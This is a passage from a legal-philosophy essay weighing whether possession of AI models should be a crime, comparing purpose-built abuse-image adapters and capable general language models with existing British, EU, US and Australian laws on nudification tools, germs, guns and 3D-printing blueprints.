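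Yaffe's exception can protect someone who finds such a file by accident. For example, a woman might discover an adapter on a second-hand laptop and keep it for two days until she can hand the machine to the police. The exception covers her because she is already getting rid of the file, and deleting it herself would destroy evidence. It does not help the tester, who intends to keep her copy and so needs official permission.

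The argument doesn't establish which things people ought to get rid of. Under the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Requirement of voluntary act* (2016), a person can be guilty of an offence for an omission unaccompanied by action only if the law defining the offence expressly says so or another law imposes a duty to act. A ban on possession creates that duty, and Yaffe shows that a legislature can punish people for breaching it without giving up the rule about acts and omissions. The same would be true of a ban on chess programs or on the language-model holder's model, which he could also delete in seconds. The case for treating the adapter holder differently therefore has to rest on the wrong to the child and the lack of any lawful use.

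## The case against punishing possession

Critics of possession offences can agree that no private person has a good reason to keep an adapter made to generate abuse images. They object to imprisoning someone for keeping it without proof that he used it or meant to. Most of these critics wrote about guns, drugs and burglary tools before anyone could download an image model, and some of their arguments apply to weights much better than others.

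### Policing people through their things

Dubber argues that possession offences, like vagrancy laws, let the police remove people they regard as trouble without proving that they have hurt anyone. He thinks American police and prosecutors now prefer possession charges to vagrancy charges, because possession charges can be applied inside the home, carry far longer sentences and are less open to constitutional challenge.

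Dubber counted 153 possession offences in New York, and in 1998 one in five prison or jail sentences in the state was for one of them. Police there made 106,565 arrests for possession that year, but only 295 of those cases reached a verdict from a judge or jury, and 129 of those verdicts were acquittals. That is a high proportion, though people with a good defence are the most likely to insist on a trial. Dubber reports that virtually all defendants in possession cases plead guilty, so prosecutors rarely have to prove their case.

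Dubber's deeper complaint is that possession laws treat people as dangerous because they have a dangerous object. Under medieval law, a householder was liable only after his dog or axe had done damage, and he could avoid paying by giving it up as soon as he found out. A modern possessor can go to prison before the object has done anything. Dubber also notes that the law often punishes simple possession but not preparing to use the object, even though preparation is closer to harm.

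The difficulty of proving that someone used a model doesn't explain why having one is wrong, though supporters of the new British offence argue that police need it for that reason. Dubber describes a New York man who was acquitted of several burglary charges but convicted of possessing the loot, for which the judge gave him 25 years to life. A prosecutor who can't prove that the adapter holder made any pictures would likewise charge him with having the file. The court would then be punishing him for something nobody has proved, unless supporters can explain why having the file is itself wrong.

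Part of Dubber's case depends on how police find drugs and guns. An officer who frisks a stranger for one may find the other. A frisk won't reveal an adapter, and finding one usually means seizing and searching a computer. A ban on purpose-built models is therefore unlikely to lead to mass arrests on the street. A ban on capable general models would be closer to what he fears, because so many people would have them that police would have to choose whom to pursue.

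Drawing conclusions about a person from an object is also more reasonable for some objects than for others. New York law presumes that the people in a car with an illegal gun possess it, but we can infer very little about a passenger from the gun's presence. We can infer a good deal about someone who went looking for an adapter made for abuse images, which is a reason to make the prosecution prove that he went looking for it.

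### Before anyone has done harm

The English legal scholar Andrew Ashworth, whose objection is narrower than Dubber's, criticises offences that punish people for having something on the ground that it might later cause serious harm. He thinks many of these offences are unfair because they fit badly with the basic doctrines of criminal law and with the proper limits on crimes of endangerment. He makes exceptions for offences that require proof of a further intention and for those that punish someone for failing to keep a dangerous object safe.

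Neither the British offence nor Tennessee's requires a further intention, so neither qualifies for the first exception. A duty of safekeeping makes sense for a farmer who leaves a loaded shotgun in an unlocked shed, but little sense for the language-model holder, because anyone who might steal his copy can download the model from the same website. The duty would make more sense for an employee of an AI company who took home the weights of an unpublished model.

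Ashworth's objection applies only to offences justified by the risk of what holders might do, such as a ban on purpose-built models that depict nobody in particular. If the likeness argument is right, a ban on adapters trained on images of Olivia's abuse doesn't depend on that risk, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan go much further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). Simons, in *Retributivism Refined*, compares their view to an old rule about criminal attempts, under which a person is guilty only after doing the last thing he believes necessary to bring about the harm. Alexander and Ferzan extend the idea to risky acts, such as dangerous driving. They argue that a person becomes culpable by unleashing a risk that he believes he can no longer fully control through his own reason and will. On this view, a man who has planned a murder and is carrying a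 loaded gun is not yet culpable if he believes that the gun endangers nobody yet, because he can still go home.

The adapter holder is innocent on this view, even if he intends to run the file tonight. If he uploads it to a forum, he gives up control of it, and strangers decide how it is used. The theory therefore supports punishing people who supply purpose-built models, but not people who merely keep them. It might also support punishing a man who shares his computer with someone he expects to use the adapter, since he knows he lacks complete control over it.

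Many people will find this too lenient. Under the Model Penal Code, a would-be murderer is guilty of attempt once he has taken a "substantial step" towards the killing, which can come well before he pulls the trigger. Someone who accepts the theory can reply that police may take the gun away without punishing its owner. A law could similarly let police seize and erase a purpose-built adapter without giving its holder a criminal record. That would not satisfy people who think the holder has already wronged a child, but it would deal with the risk from that copy.

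The philosopher R. A. Duff gives grounds for condemning some conduct earlier than Alexander and Ferzan would. His *Criminalizing Endangerment* distinguishes attacks, which are hostile acts intended to do harm, from endangerment without an attack. A driver who races through a village may wish everyone well and still do wrong, because he exposes people to an unjustified risk. A person can therefore deserve punishment even if he intends no harm and none occurs.

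Duff also distinguishes endangering others from being a dangerous person, which makes his account less useful to supporters of a possession offence. A loaded gun on a kitchen table endangers the children in the house whatever its owner is like, whereas an adapter on a private laptop endangers nobody unless its holder is inclined to run it. The risk therefore seems to come from the holder. Having the file may be good evidence that he is dangerous, but possession is hard to describe as an act of endangerment.

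Duff himself has complained about the spread of "ancillary offences", which punish conduct that might contribute to some other crime. His examples from Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, in *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, include possessing an article in circumstances that reasonably suggest a terrorist purpose. A model could presumably be such an article. If police found the language-model holder's computer next to a list of targets and a written threat, they might already be able to charge an offence based on the circumstances rather than the model's abilities.

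### Remote harm and later choices

Any picture the adapter holder might make next week is a remote harm, one that occurs only if he or someone else later chooses to cause it. Liberal theories of criminal law usually begin with the harm principle, which allows the state to coerce people only because of harm to others. But Duff and Marshall (2015) point out that writers use this name for two different principles. One concerns whether a ban would prevent harm, and the other whether the banned conduct itself causes or risks harm.

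The difference matters a great deal for the man who has the language model. If fewer people had models like his, there might be fewer attacks, and a ban could then satisfy the principle about prevention. But that would not show that this man, who writes software and has no interest in attacking anyone, is causing or risking harm.

In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), A. P. Simester and Andreas von Hirsch try to explain when a later choice can fairly count against someone who acted earlier. Ferzan (2013) reviews the book in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*. Simester and von Hirsch require criminal conduct to be both harmful and wrongful, but conduct can count as harmful because it leads to harm, even if only through another person's decision. Owning a gun can therefore satisfy the harm requirement, even though it harms nobody until someone misuses it.

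The limit comes from the requirement of wrongfulness, because the further someone's conduct is from the eventual harm, the harder it is to say that he acted wrongly with respect to it. Simester and von Hirsch would punish him only if the harm can fairly be imputed to him. That depends on what they call normative involvement, which means roughly that he must endorse or share in the later choice through his own conduct. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a stranger has no share in the burglary that follows, unless he recommended the crowbar for the back door of a particular house.

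Someone who has an adapter may have been involved in its making. A man who commissions an adapter of a particular child, for instance, has clearly encouraged someone to make it. That is a good reason to punish him, but it concerns how he got the file and doesn't apply to everyone who has one. Unless there is proof that a holder has already decided to produce illegal pictures, charging him for pictures he might produce later assumes that he will choose to make them.

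Possessing a language model does not involve the holder in other people's crimes. If a stranger uses another copy of the same model to attack a hospital's computers, the holder has neither helped nor encouraged the attack. A person who downloads a popular model is not endorsing everything other people do with it.

Ferzan thinks Simester and von Hirsch leave too much undecided because they never explain what makes conduct wrong. They accept that a state can create new moral reasons by law, for instance by solving a coordination problem. Once the law requires everyone to drive on one side of the road, it is wrong to drive on the other. A government could argue that a rule against keeping powerful models works the same way, so that a person who ignores it does wrong however harmless his plans. We would need to know whether the rule is a good one to answer that argument, and the theory gives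 legislators little help in deciding this.

### Husak's constraints

The American philosopher Douglas Husak's *Overcriminalization* (2008) sets out more detailed tests. Overcriminalization means having too much criminal law. Gardner's review, also titled *Overcriminalization*, explains that Husak uses the term to mean both that there are too many separate offences and that together they cover too much of what people do. Husak's later *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* cautions that theorists disagree about what makes a law criminal, and that those who define criminal law broadly are more likely to think there is too much of it.

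Additional offences give prosecutors spare charges, which they can use to press people into pleading guilty. Britain's separate offences for a purpose-built model and its instructions could be used this way. Husak presents the growing discretion of police and prosecutors as a regrettable result of having so many crimes. Rocío Lorca Ferreccio, introducing the Spanish edition of his book, *Sobrecriminalización* (2013), wonders whether that discretion is the purpose of having them.

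The book proposes seven constraints on criminal law, which Green, in *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*, sets out in order:

- the law must aim to prevent a nontrivial harm or evil;
- the conduct must be wrongful;
- the offender must deserve the punishment, including the amount of it;
- those who want the law must carry the burden of justifying it;
- the state must have a legitimate and substantial interest at stake;
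- the law must directly advance that interest;
- the law must reach no further than it needs to.

Husak explains the burden of justification with an imaginary ban on doughnuts. The freedom to eat doughnuts is not worth much, so the state needs only a weak reason to discourage people from eating them. It needs a much better reason to imprison them for it, because everyone has a strong interest in not being punished. The example partly answers the argument that the adapter holder has nothing lawful to lose. Although he loses nothing of value when police take his file, he would lose a great deal if a court then sent him to prison for five years.

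The book adds special versions of its constraints for crimes of risk. Husak had worked out an earlier set of conditions in a 1995 article. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, calls a crime consummate if it does harm every time someone commits it, as rape and theft do. Most possession offences are nonconsummate, since they only raise the risk of some other harm. He proposes five further conditions for these:

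- the eventual harm must be something the state could rightly punish a person for causing on purpose;
- the offender must be highly culpable with respect to that harm;
- the conduct must really make the harm more likely;
- the conduct must not be too remote from the harm;
- a person who voluntarily gives up the project in time should escape liability.

He is tentative about the last of these, and he does not think that a law is justified merely because it meets all five.

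### The adapter holder under Husak's tests

Suppose the prosecution has proved that the adapter was made to produce abuse images and that its holder knew this. A ban clearly targets a serious evil that the state has a substantial interest in preventing. The likeness argument also gives good reason to think that keeping the file is wrong, at least if it was trained on images of real abuse.

That argument might even mean that the five extra conditions don't apply to this case. Husak allows that a few possession offences do harm every time, such as possessing radioactive materials, which are harmful even if nobody uses them. If keeping an adapter of Olivia always harms her, it belongs in the same group. But Husak's definition of harm requires a setback to someone's interests as well as a wrong, and it is hard to identify a setback if she never hears of the file.

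The principle that people should be punished no more than they deserve is a problem for the British law in particular, because it sets a single maximum sentence for possessing, making or selling such a model. Tennessee's three grades of felony fit that principle better.

Supporters of a ban need evidence to meet the constraints on justification and effectiveness, and so far they have little. Gardner presses this point harder than Husak does. He argues that legislators can easily name a harm they want to prevent but seldom check whether a ban would prevent it, and that a ban can drive an activity underground, where it is harder to supervise. Much of the trade in these models is probably already underground.

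The ban does better on Husak's requirement that a law be no broader than necessary. A narrower law could punish only people who possess a purpose-built model and intend to make images with it. This would spare someone who never meant to run the model, but it would also let every holder claim to have had no such intent. Husak's requirement rules out a broad law only if a narrower one would work equally well, and supporters of the ban can fairly doubt that this one would.

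If the likeness argument does not settle the question, the five conditions for crimes of risk apply. The British offence meets the first, because making the images is already a crime in Britain. The same condition rules out one argument in the papers supporting the Australian bill, that this material makes abuse seem normal. Holding or spreading a vile attitude is not usually a crime, so the state cannot punish someone for possessing something merely because it might encourage such an attitude.

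The British and Tennessee laws are both hard to reconcile with Husak's requirement that the offender be culpable for the eventual harm, which here is the pictures. Intending to make them would be enough, and he leaves open whether recklessness would be. But the holder's intentions do not matter under either law. It is also unclear how someone could be reckless about his own future decision. A reckless driver cannot be sure that a child won't step into the road, but the adapter holder can decide not to run the file.

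Supporters can reply that ordinary image models are free and easy to find, so a man who chose this one almost certainly wanted it for its purpose. That inference is strong if he searched for the file by name, but weaker if it came in a folder with a thousand others. Either way, it concerns his intention, and a legislature that relies on it could ask the jury to decide whether it is true.

Causation is a weaker objection, because having an adapter trained to depict a particular child makes pictures of that child more likely, at least across holders in general. Husak adds that defendants should be allowed to show that their own cases were different. The tester could easily do so, but British law would still require her to have official permission.

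Husak's requirement that the conduct not be too remote is harder to apply. He thinks that ordering a disguise for a robbery is too early a point for liability, even if the buyer intends to commit the robbery. The adapter holder needs only a base model and a few minutes, so he is closer to his crime than the buyer of the disguise. But one of Husak's reasons for the requirement is that responsible people often take steps to avoid the harm. Many people who get drunk in a bar take a taxi home, so a law against getting drunk in a bar would punish them even though they were never going to drive. Some holders may likewise never run the file, though deleting it would be a clearer step to avoid the harm.

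Husak would also protect someone who took control of an illegal weapon to destroy it or hand it to the police, as would Yaffe, who defends possession crimes. Husak's last condition might go further and protect a man who downloads an adapter, changes his mind and deletes it the next day, even though he has already committed the offence under the British Act.

### The language-model holder under Husak's tests

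A law against possessing the language model would aim to prevent a very serious harm, an attack that could hurt thousands of people. The state's interest is even larger here, and the attack itself would be a crime. But a ban on almost any dangerous thing would pass these easy tests.

The most obvious objection to the ban is that possession isn't wrong. It is hard to see why a holder who downloaded a published model and writes software with it would deserve punishment. Gardner argues, however, that the wrongfulness constraint has almost no force of its own, because doing something becomes wrong once a morally acceptable law forbids it. We therefore can't judge whether the ban is acceptable by asking whether the holder does wrong, since that depends on whether the ban is acceptable. Gardner makes the same complaint about desert. If he is right, the case against the ban has to rest on the other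 constraints.

The burden of justification is heavier here than in the adapter holder's case. The language-model holder would lose a useful tool and might go to prison, whereas the doughnut eater gives up only a small pleasure. The ban would also reach much further than it needs to, since it would cover every programmer with such a model to stop a few attackers. A law against possessing a model with intent to carry out an attack would not cover those programmers. Confiscating a programmer's copy may also do little to advance the state's interest, since an attacker can download another.

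Someone who holds a language model's weights, but neither intends an attack nor has thought about helping with one, is not culpable for any attack. Husak says that selling a gun raises the chance of a gun crime, but that this alone cannot justify punishing the seller. The holder of the weights has done less than the seller, because he hasn't given anyone anything.

A programmer who possesses the weights also has a good argument on causation if he may rely on his own record. A few of the very many holders might attempt an attack, but he can show years of ordinary programming. An attack would usually be more remote as well. A cyberattack would require him to choose a target and get past its defences, and a weapon would require materials that no model can supply. The condition about giving up in time doesn't apply to him, because he has never started an attack.

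A defender of the ban can answer that the law often punishes people who pose no danger. Fissell calls such laws abstract endangerment statutes in *Abstract risk and the politics of the criminal law*. A speed limit, for example, applies even to an expert driver on an empty road. He says the ban on underage possession of alcohol is doubly abstract, because a young person may be mature and may never drink the alcohol she has. A ban on capable general models would resemble the alcohol ban, since most holders don't want to attack anyone and most copies will never be used to help with an attack.

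People who justify punishment by deterrence can accept such laws if they reduce harm overall. Those who think punishment must be deserved need another argument. Duff argues that a driver who ignores the speed limit because he trusts his own skill is arrogant, even if he is right about his skill, because he claims a freedom he would not want every other driver to claim. Similarly, someone who holds a language model may know that he is safe, but his neighbours have only his word for it, and every other holder would say the same.

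This is a good reply, but it assumes that the rule deserves his deference. Fissell objects that defenders of these statutes take for granted that a legislature judges risk better than the people it punishes, when legislatures have failings of their own. Legislators can base speed limits on decades of accident records, but they have nothing comparable for open-weight models. A ban would probably have to rely on test scores for dangerous abilities, which may be a poor guide to how often anyone uses a model in an attack. Someone who fears a catastrophe will answer that we cannot wait for that kind of evidence.

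*Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* (2010) raises a different doubt about whether Husak's constraints would hold back a determined government. It argues that new British offences on terrorism and money laundering satisfy those constraints once we understand the offences as protecting people who are vulnerable to crime. A government could defend a ban on the language-model holder's model in the same way, by saying that he already harms other people because they have to live with what he might do. Possession would then always be harmful, and the extra conditions for crimes of risk would no longer apply, as they would not for an adapter of Olivia. But Olivia's complaint is about a file that someone made from images of her own abuse, whereas anyone could complain about what the language-model holder might do, and his neighbours could make the same complaint about what he might do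 with his car.

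## The case for punishing makers, suppliers and users only

A legislature that regards purpose-built models as a serious evil can punish the people who build, adapt or supply them, and those who use them to commit crimes, without making possession alone a crime. Under such a law, a man who trained an adapter to make abuse images of a named child could go to prison, as could anyone who ran it for that purpose. Someone who only downloaded the adapter could not be imprisoned if nobody could prove that he had used it.

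In 2026, Britain took this approach to tools that fake intimate images of adults, although the same Act makes it a crime to possess a model made to generate child abuse images. The European Union seems to be taking this approach even to those models.

### The British law on fake intimate images

"Nudification" tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which the Crime and Policing Act added, has applied to them since 29 June 2026. The text published by the UK government makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A purported intimate image is a fake that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. As in the offence on child abuse models, "thing" includes electronic information and services. A thing that only helps to create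 the images still counts as a generator, so a model adapter can be one.

Other offences deal with users. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, says it is now illegal in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask another person to create one. That law took effect in February 2026. Sharing such images is also a crime. Someone who merely keeps a nudification model on a laptop commits none of these offences.

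The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), which assesses the measure against the European Convention on Human Rights, classes making and supplying as strict liability offences, meaning that guilt does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. The prosecution must prove that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered the thing, and that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would consider that he did so for use as a generator. A developer whose app undresses people in photographs therefore can't avoid guilt by saying he thought of it as a fashion tool.

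A defendant has a defence if he proves he took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the thing to make such images without consent. This is a reverse burden, a rule that makes the accused prove a point in his own defence. The two departments think it fair because a developer knows what precautions he took, and because the offence would be much harder to prosecute if the Crown had to prove he had not taken them.

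The defence suits a company that runs its tool on its own servers, because the company can ask for proof of consent, refuse photographs of strangers and close accounts. Someone who publishes weights can do none of this afterwards, and users can switch off any filter he supplies. If he had tuned the model to undress people in photographs, a court might well decide that the only reasonable step was not to publish it, but the Act does not settle this.

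The maximum sentence is three years, two years less than the maximum for child abuse models. People who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime have further defences, as do the security services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Under a law like this, the tester could keep her file without anyone's permission, and if she had to alter it for her work, she could rely on the crime-prevention defence.

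### Why Parliament left possession out

Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led an independent review of pornography, tried to criminalise possession as well. Her amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments*, would have punished any adult who intentionally possessed, obtained or stored software whose primary purpose was to create or alter images of another person in an intimate state. It would also have punished possessing any software with intent to make such images. In either case, a defendant could have avoided conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The House of Lords passed the amendment on 2 March 2026 by 144 votes to 140.

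Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, had argued against the amendment that day, in a speech included in Parallel Parliament's *All 22 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 2nd Mar 2026* (2026), which reproduces the official record. She said that the law already banned people from using these tools to create images without consent, and that people commonly reach the tools through a website or chatbot without downloading anything. The amendment might therefore cover a downloaded tool but not a very similar one on a website, which she called an "unworkable discrepancy".

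Neither reason explains why the government took the opposite view of child abuse models, since making abuse images was already a crime too and an offender can also use such a model through a website. The discrepancy also isn't obviously unworkable. Someone who uses a nudification website commits an offence as soon as they make an image without consent, and the site's owner may commit one by supplying the service. A possession offence would add a way to charge people who run the tool on their own machines.

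There are better reasons for treating the two kinds of tool differently. Adults can consent to intimate images of themselves, including fake ones, so a nudification tool has some lawful uses. Bertin's amendment did not mention consent, so a couple who used such a tool on each other's photographs would have had to prove a reasonable excuse. Child abuse material is also illegal in itself, whereas non-consensual intimate images are not, as Baroness Owen, another Conservative peer, pointed out in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). It would be strange to imprison someone for possessing a nudification tool when he could lawfully keep the images it produced.

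The government asked MPs to remove Bertin's amendment on 14 April. In Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, says that a possession offence would not make "a meaningful difference" given the other measures. Her better argument is that a ban on supply triggers duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. Social media companies must take down content that supplies the tools, and search engines must make it less visible. The Commons rejected the amendment on the ground that these duties and the new offence together amount to an "effective ban".

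Levitt repeated the argument in the Lords two days later. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she thanked Bertin for supporting the approach the government had chosen. Section 66I became law without a possession offence, and the Home Office issued its police guidance on 15 October, more than three months after the section took effect.

The duties on platforms should make nudification tools harder for casual users to find, which may prevent a good deal of abuse. But they do nothing about models that people have already downloaded, so "effective ban" is too strong a term.

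### Two European measures

On 22 June 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed on a new directive on child sexual abuse. The IWF (2026) reports that every member state will have to criminalise designing, adapting, distributing and supplying AI systems built specifically to generate CSAM. The IWF mentions possession only in connection with AI-generated abuse material and instruction manuals. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes the same division. The Parliament had wanted to criminalise possessing the models as well, but these summaries suggest that the agreed directive does not require this.

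The deal was provisional, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, still had to endorse it. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child protection groups, expected work on the final text to take some months. The exact wording will matter because a court might, for example, doubt that an adapter on its own is an "AI system", a problem that the British word "thing" avoids. Governments will have three years to change their criminal law. The directive sets only a minimum standard, so any of them could add a possession offence, and ECLAG encourages them to go beyond that minimum.

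If the final text keeps the division, someone who has a model built to make abuse images and written instructions for making them could go to prison for keeping the instructions but, in some countries, not for keeping the model. The manuals offence also covers guidance on abusing children in person, which may explain why negotiators wanted it, but not why instructions for making the images should be treated more severely than the model. Britain avoids this inconsistency by punishing possession of both.

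The EU's other measure is an amendment to its AI Act, which regulates AI products. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the version agreed in May prohibits anyone from putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from creating them. It also prohibits "deployers" from using a system to create them. The Parliament passed the amendment on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

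None of the three prohibitions covers someone who only possesses a model. Even a person who makes images at home may fall outside them, because the AI Act as passed in 2024 does not count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Any case against such people has to be brought under national criminal law.

The ban on selling systems without reasonable safety measures goes further than a purpose test, because a company can break it by selling a general model it never meant for abuse. The illustrator could keep using her image model for book covers, but the company that supplied it would have to take precautions.

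### What the law can ask of a supplier

The best argument for concentrating punishment on makers and suppliers is that their actions affect other people. Even Alexander and Ferzan, whose theory would not punish mere possession, could punish someone for uploading a purpose-built adapter. Under Simester and von Hirsch's test, a supplier who advertised the adapter for making abuse images also shares responsibility for what his customers do.

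Suppliers are also probably far fewer than holders. By Hawkins and colleagues' figures, model variants of identifiable people were downloaded an average of roughly 430 times each. The ratio of holders to suppliers may differ, because some people publish many variants and others download many. Still, stopping one popular supplier early could prevent hundreds of copies, whereas convicting one holder removes only that person's. Suppliers also have to tell people what they are offering, which makes their purpose easier to prove.

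The law can reasonably require a supplier to take precautions that it could not require of a private holder. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, complained in March that the government's offences let companies off if their general-purpose software made abusive images because nobody had bothered to add protections. Levitt replied that the criminal law very rarely punishes accidents. Kidron answered that people who accidentally poison children's food are not excused. Her comparison works well for suppliers but not for private holders, since we expect food companies, rather than families, to test food for safety.

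Levitt's reply is also hard to reconcile with section 66I, which her department had described as a strict liability offence. The reasonable-person test protects a developer whose general model happens to be able to make these images, but a developer who honestly failed to see what his product was for can still be convicted.

Kidron wanted to go further, but the Lords rejected her clause on risk assessments for child abuse image generation by 145 votes to 121, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). They did pass her amendments on chatbots, which are closer to the case of someone who holds a language model. One would have made it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to create or supply a chatbot that produces tactics or target selection for terrorist offences, or to supply a chatbot without assessing that risk. The Commons rejected these amendments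 in April and proposed instead that the government report by the end of 2026 on its progress towards regulating illegal AI-generated content.

The language-model holder could have kept his model under Kidron's amendments, because the duties fell on whoever created or supplied it. But a strict law on suppliers can still affect him. The main offence applied a capability test, since it depended on what the chatbot produced. Suppliers would have had a defence if they took reasonable steps and gave users a way to report its output. A company that runs a chatbot can act on such a report. A developer who has published the weights can't change the copies people already have, so it might decide not to publish its next model. Programmers then couldn't use that model, even though possessing it would be legal.

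### The man who downloads a model and deletes the pictures

This approach gives the police little to use against someone who downloads a finished model, runs it at home and deletes every picture, the case supporters of possession offences worry about most. If he had trained the model himself, prosecutors could at least charge him with making it.

A British prosecutor might argue that downloading a model counts as making one. English courts have accepted a similar argument about indecent photographs of children, reasoning that a download creates a new copy. The argument looks weaker under section 66I, because Jones told MPs that the offence was aimed at developers, and Parliament considered and rejected a possession offence.

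British courts may also be unable to punish suppliers. When Bertin objected that the offence would not extend beyond British apps, Levitt accepted that this is "always the problem with criminal offences". Section 66I covers what British nationals and organisations do abroad, but not what a foreign developer does in their own country. If the developer is anonymous or lives in a country that will not cooperate, a British court may be able to punish only the person who downloaded the model. Levitt answered that regulation has a wider reach. It can make a foreign tool harder to find in Britain, though a determined person may still get a copy from someone they know.

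Courts could take purpose-built models away from people even if possession were not a crime. Bertin's amendment would have let a court order a convicted person to delete the software, whereas the deletion orders the government introduced are for images. Judges may need prompting to use such powers. Owen cited research by the journalist Shanti Das on 98 image-abuse offences that went to magistrates' courts in England and Wales over six months, only three of which led to an order depriving the offender of property. A legislature could also let police erase purpose-built models without a conviction.

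Punishing only makers, suppliers and users might be enough for nudification tools, since some holders have the consent of the people in the pictures and the law doesn't treat the pictures themselves as contraband. This approach is much harder to accept for an adapter trained on images of Olivia's abuse. If the likeness argument is right, possessing the adapter wrongs her, and the law would leave that wrong unpunished.

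## The case for punishing possession of dangerous general models

To punish someone for possessing a language model, a legislature would need a capability test instead of a purpose test. Supporters of such a test can argue that a few abilities are so dangerous that nobody should have them without permission, however peaceful their plans. They can admit that the model has many lawful uses, because their concern is how many people a single misuse could hurt.

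American law already applies this reasoning to dangerous germs, and Australian law applies it to guns and to computer files for printing them.

### Germs

Under section 175(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly possesses a biological agent or toxin can go to prison for up to 10 years if research, protection or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify its type or quantity. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned to use it. A university laboratory could justify keeping a flask of anthrax far more easily than a man who keeps one in his kitchen freezer.

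If Congress applied the same wording to AI models, the person holding the language model would probably be safe, since programming is a peaceful purpose. A prosecutor could argue that nobody needs a model capable of a grave attack to write ordinary software. But skill at finding flaws in a program also helps in fixing them, so the holder could answer that the dangerous ability is part of what makes the model good at his work.

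Section 175b is stricter. It sets a maximum of five years in prison for knowingly possessing a select agent (a germ or toxin on an official list of especially dangerous ones) without the required registration, even for a peaceful purpose. Congress first passed the section after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to a U.S. House of Representatives committee report, and added the registration offence in 2002. A related statute on animal and plant diseases, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, requires officials to ensure that people who register have a lawful purpose. An official therefore considers the purpose in advance, whereas under section 175(b) a jury considers it afterwards.

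The law on smallpox comes closest to making a germ contraband. Anyone who knowingly possesses the virus faces at least 25 years in prison, and the only exception is for work by the Secretary of Health and Human Services or under the Secretary's authority. If a model could help people make something equally deadly, supporters of a ban can fairly ask why the law should treat possessing the model so differently.

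One answer is that a broken vial of smallpox can kill people even if nobody meant any harm, while a model on a disk does nothing until someone runs it. The smallpox ban also affected almost nobody, because only two official repositories still held the virus, according to Congress's findings when it passed the law. A ban on a popular open-weight model would affect a great many people.

A virus is also easier to define than a dangerous model. The statute covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, which is a capability test, but it also covers any derivative of the main strain with more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, which a laboratory can check. Nobody has a comparable measure for weights. Two models with the same dangerous ability may have entirely different weights, and an adapter can add the ability without changing any of the model's original weights.

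In the germ laws, sections 175(b) and 175b do not apply to a germ in its natural environment unless someone has cultivated, collected or extracted it, so a farmer whose soil contains anthrax commits no crime by owning the field. A law on AI could similarly exempt a model that might become dangerous after fine-tuning, and punish only a holder who fine-tunes it to bring out the dangerous ability.

### Guns and the honest owner

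Supporters can answer the objection that an honest holder does nothing wrong by pointing to gun licensing. In New South Wales, possessing a firearm without a licence or permit carries up to five years in prison, or 14 for a pistol or a prohibited firearm. Applicants must prove a genuine reason for having a gun. *Firearms and prohibited weapons offences*, a guide for judges from the Judicial Commission of New South Wales, collects the courts' explanations of this policy. One judge wrote in 2004 that it aims to control guns in the hands of honest citizens as well as to disarm criminals. Another wrote in 2008 that people who possess guns are liable to use them, and that the state cannot rely on everyone to do so safely.

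The courts enforce gun licensing rules even against people who seem to pose little danger. In one case, the owner of a firearms and security business held several gun licences, but police found two pistols he was not authorised to have. He received only a bond, but the appeal court refused to spare him a conviction.

A government could treat people who hold language models the same way. Because it cannot tell most holders from the rare one who wants to attack someone, it would require everyone to get permission first. But this reasoning relies on guns making it far easier to kill. Whether language models give their holders a comparable advantage is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between biological attacks and cyberattacks.

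New York has a more careful rule for guns that an owner could easily make more dangerous. Some semi-automatic pistols fire continuously once someone attaches a device called a pistol converter. The New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Regulation of Convertible Pistols and Pistol Converters* explains that since 25 August 2026 such a pistol has counted as a machine gun if the device is attached, but a lawful owner may still keep the pistol without it. Dealers may not sell convertible pistols from 31 May 2027. The law therefore restricts possession based on what the gun can do now, and sales based on what a buyer could easily make it do. The statute counts a pistol as convertible only if someone can alter it by hand or with common household tools, and the state police must publish a list of the pistols that qualify.

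A law on AI models could require developers to consider what users could do with cheap fine-tuning, while making holders answer only for the models they actually had. Holders could also check an official list to see whether they needed a licence, which they could never work out by looking at the numbers in the file.

### Files for printing guns

The New South Wales Parliament's *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015* also made it an offence to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the holder meant to make anything. Possession includes controlling a copy on someone else's computer, even abroad.

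That maximum is odd by the state's own standards. Making an ordinary firearm without a licence carries up to 10 years, so a person could in theory get a longer sentence for having the file than for making the gun. (For pistols and prohibited firearms the order is more sensible, with up to 20 years for making one.)

A holder can avoid conviction by proving that he did not know he had the blueprint and could not reasonably have known, or that it arrived unsolicited and he took reasonable steps to get rid of it once he knew what it was. Further defences protect law enforcement and research that the Attorney General has approved in writing.

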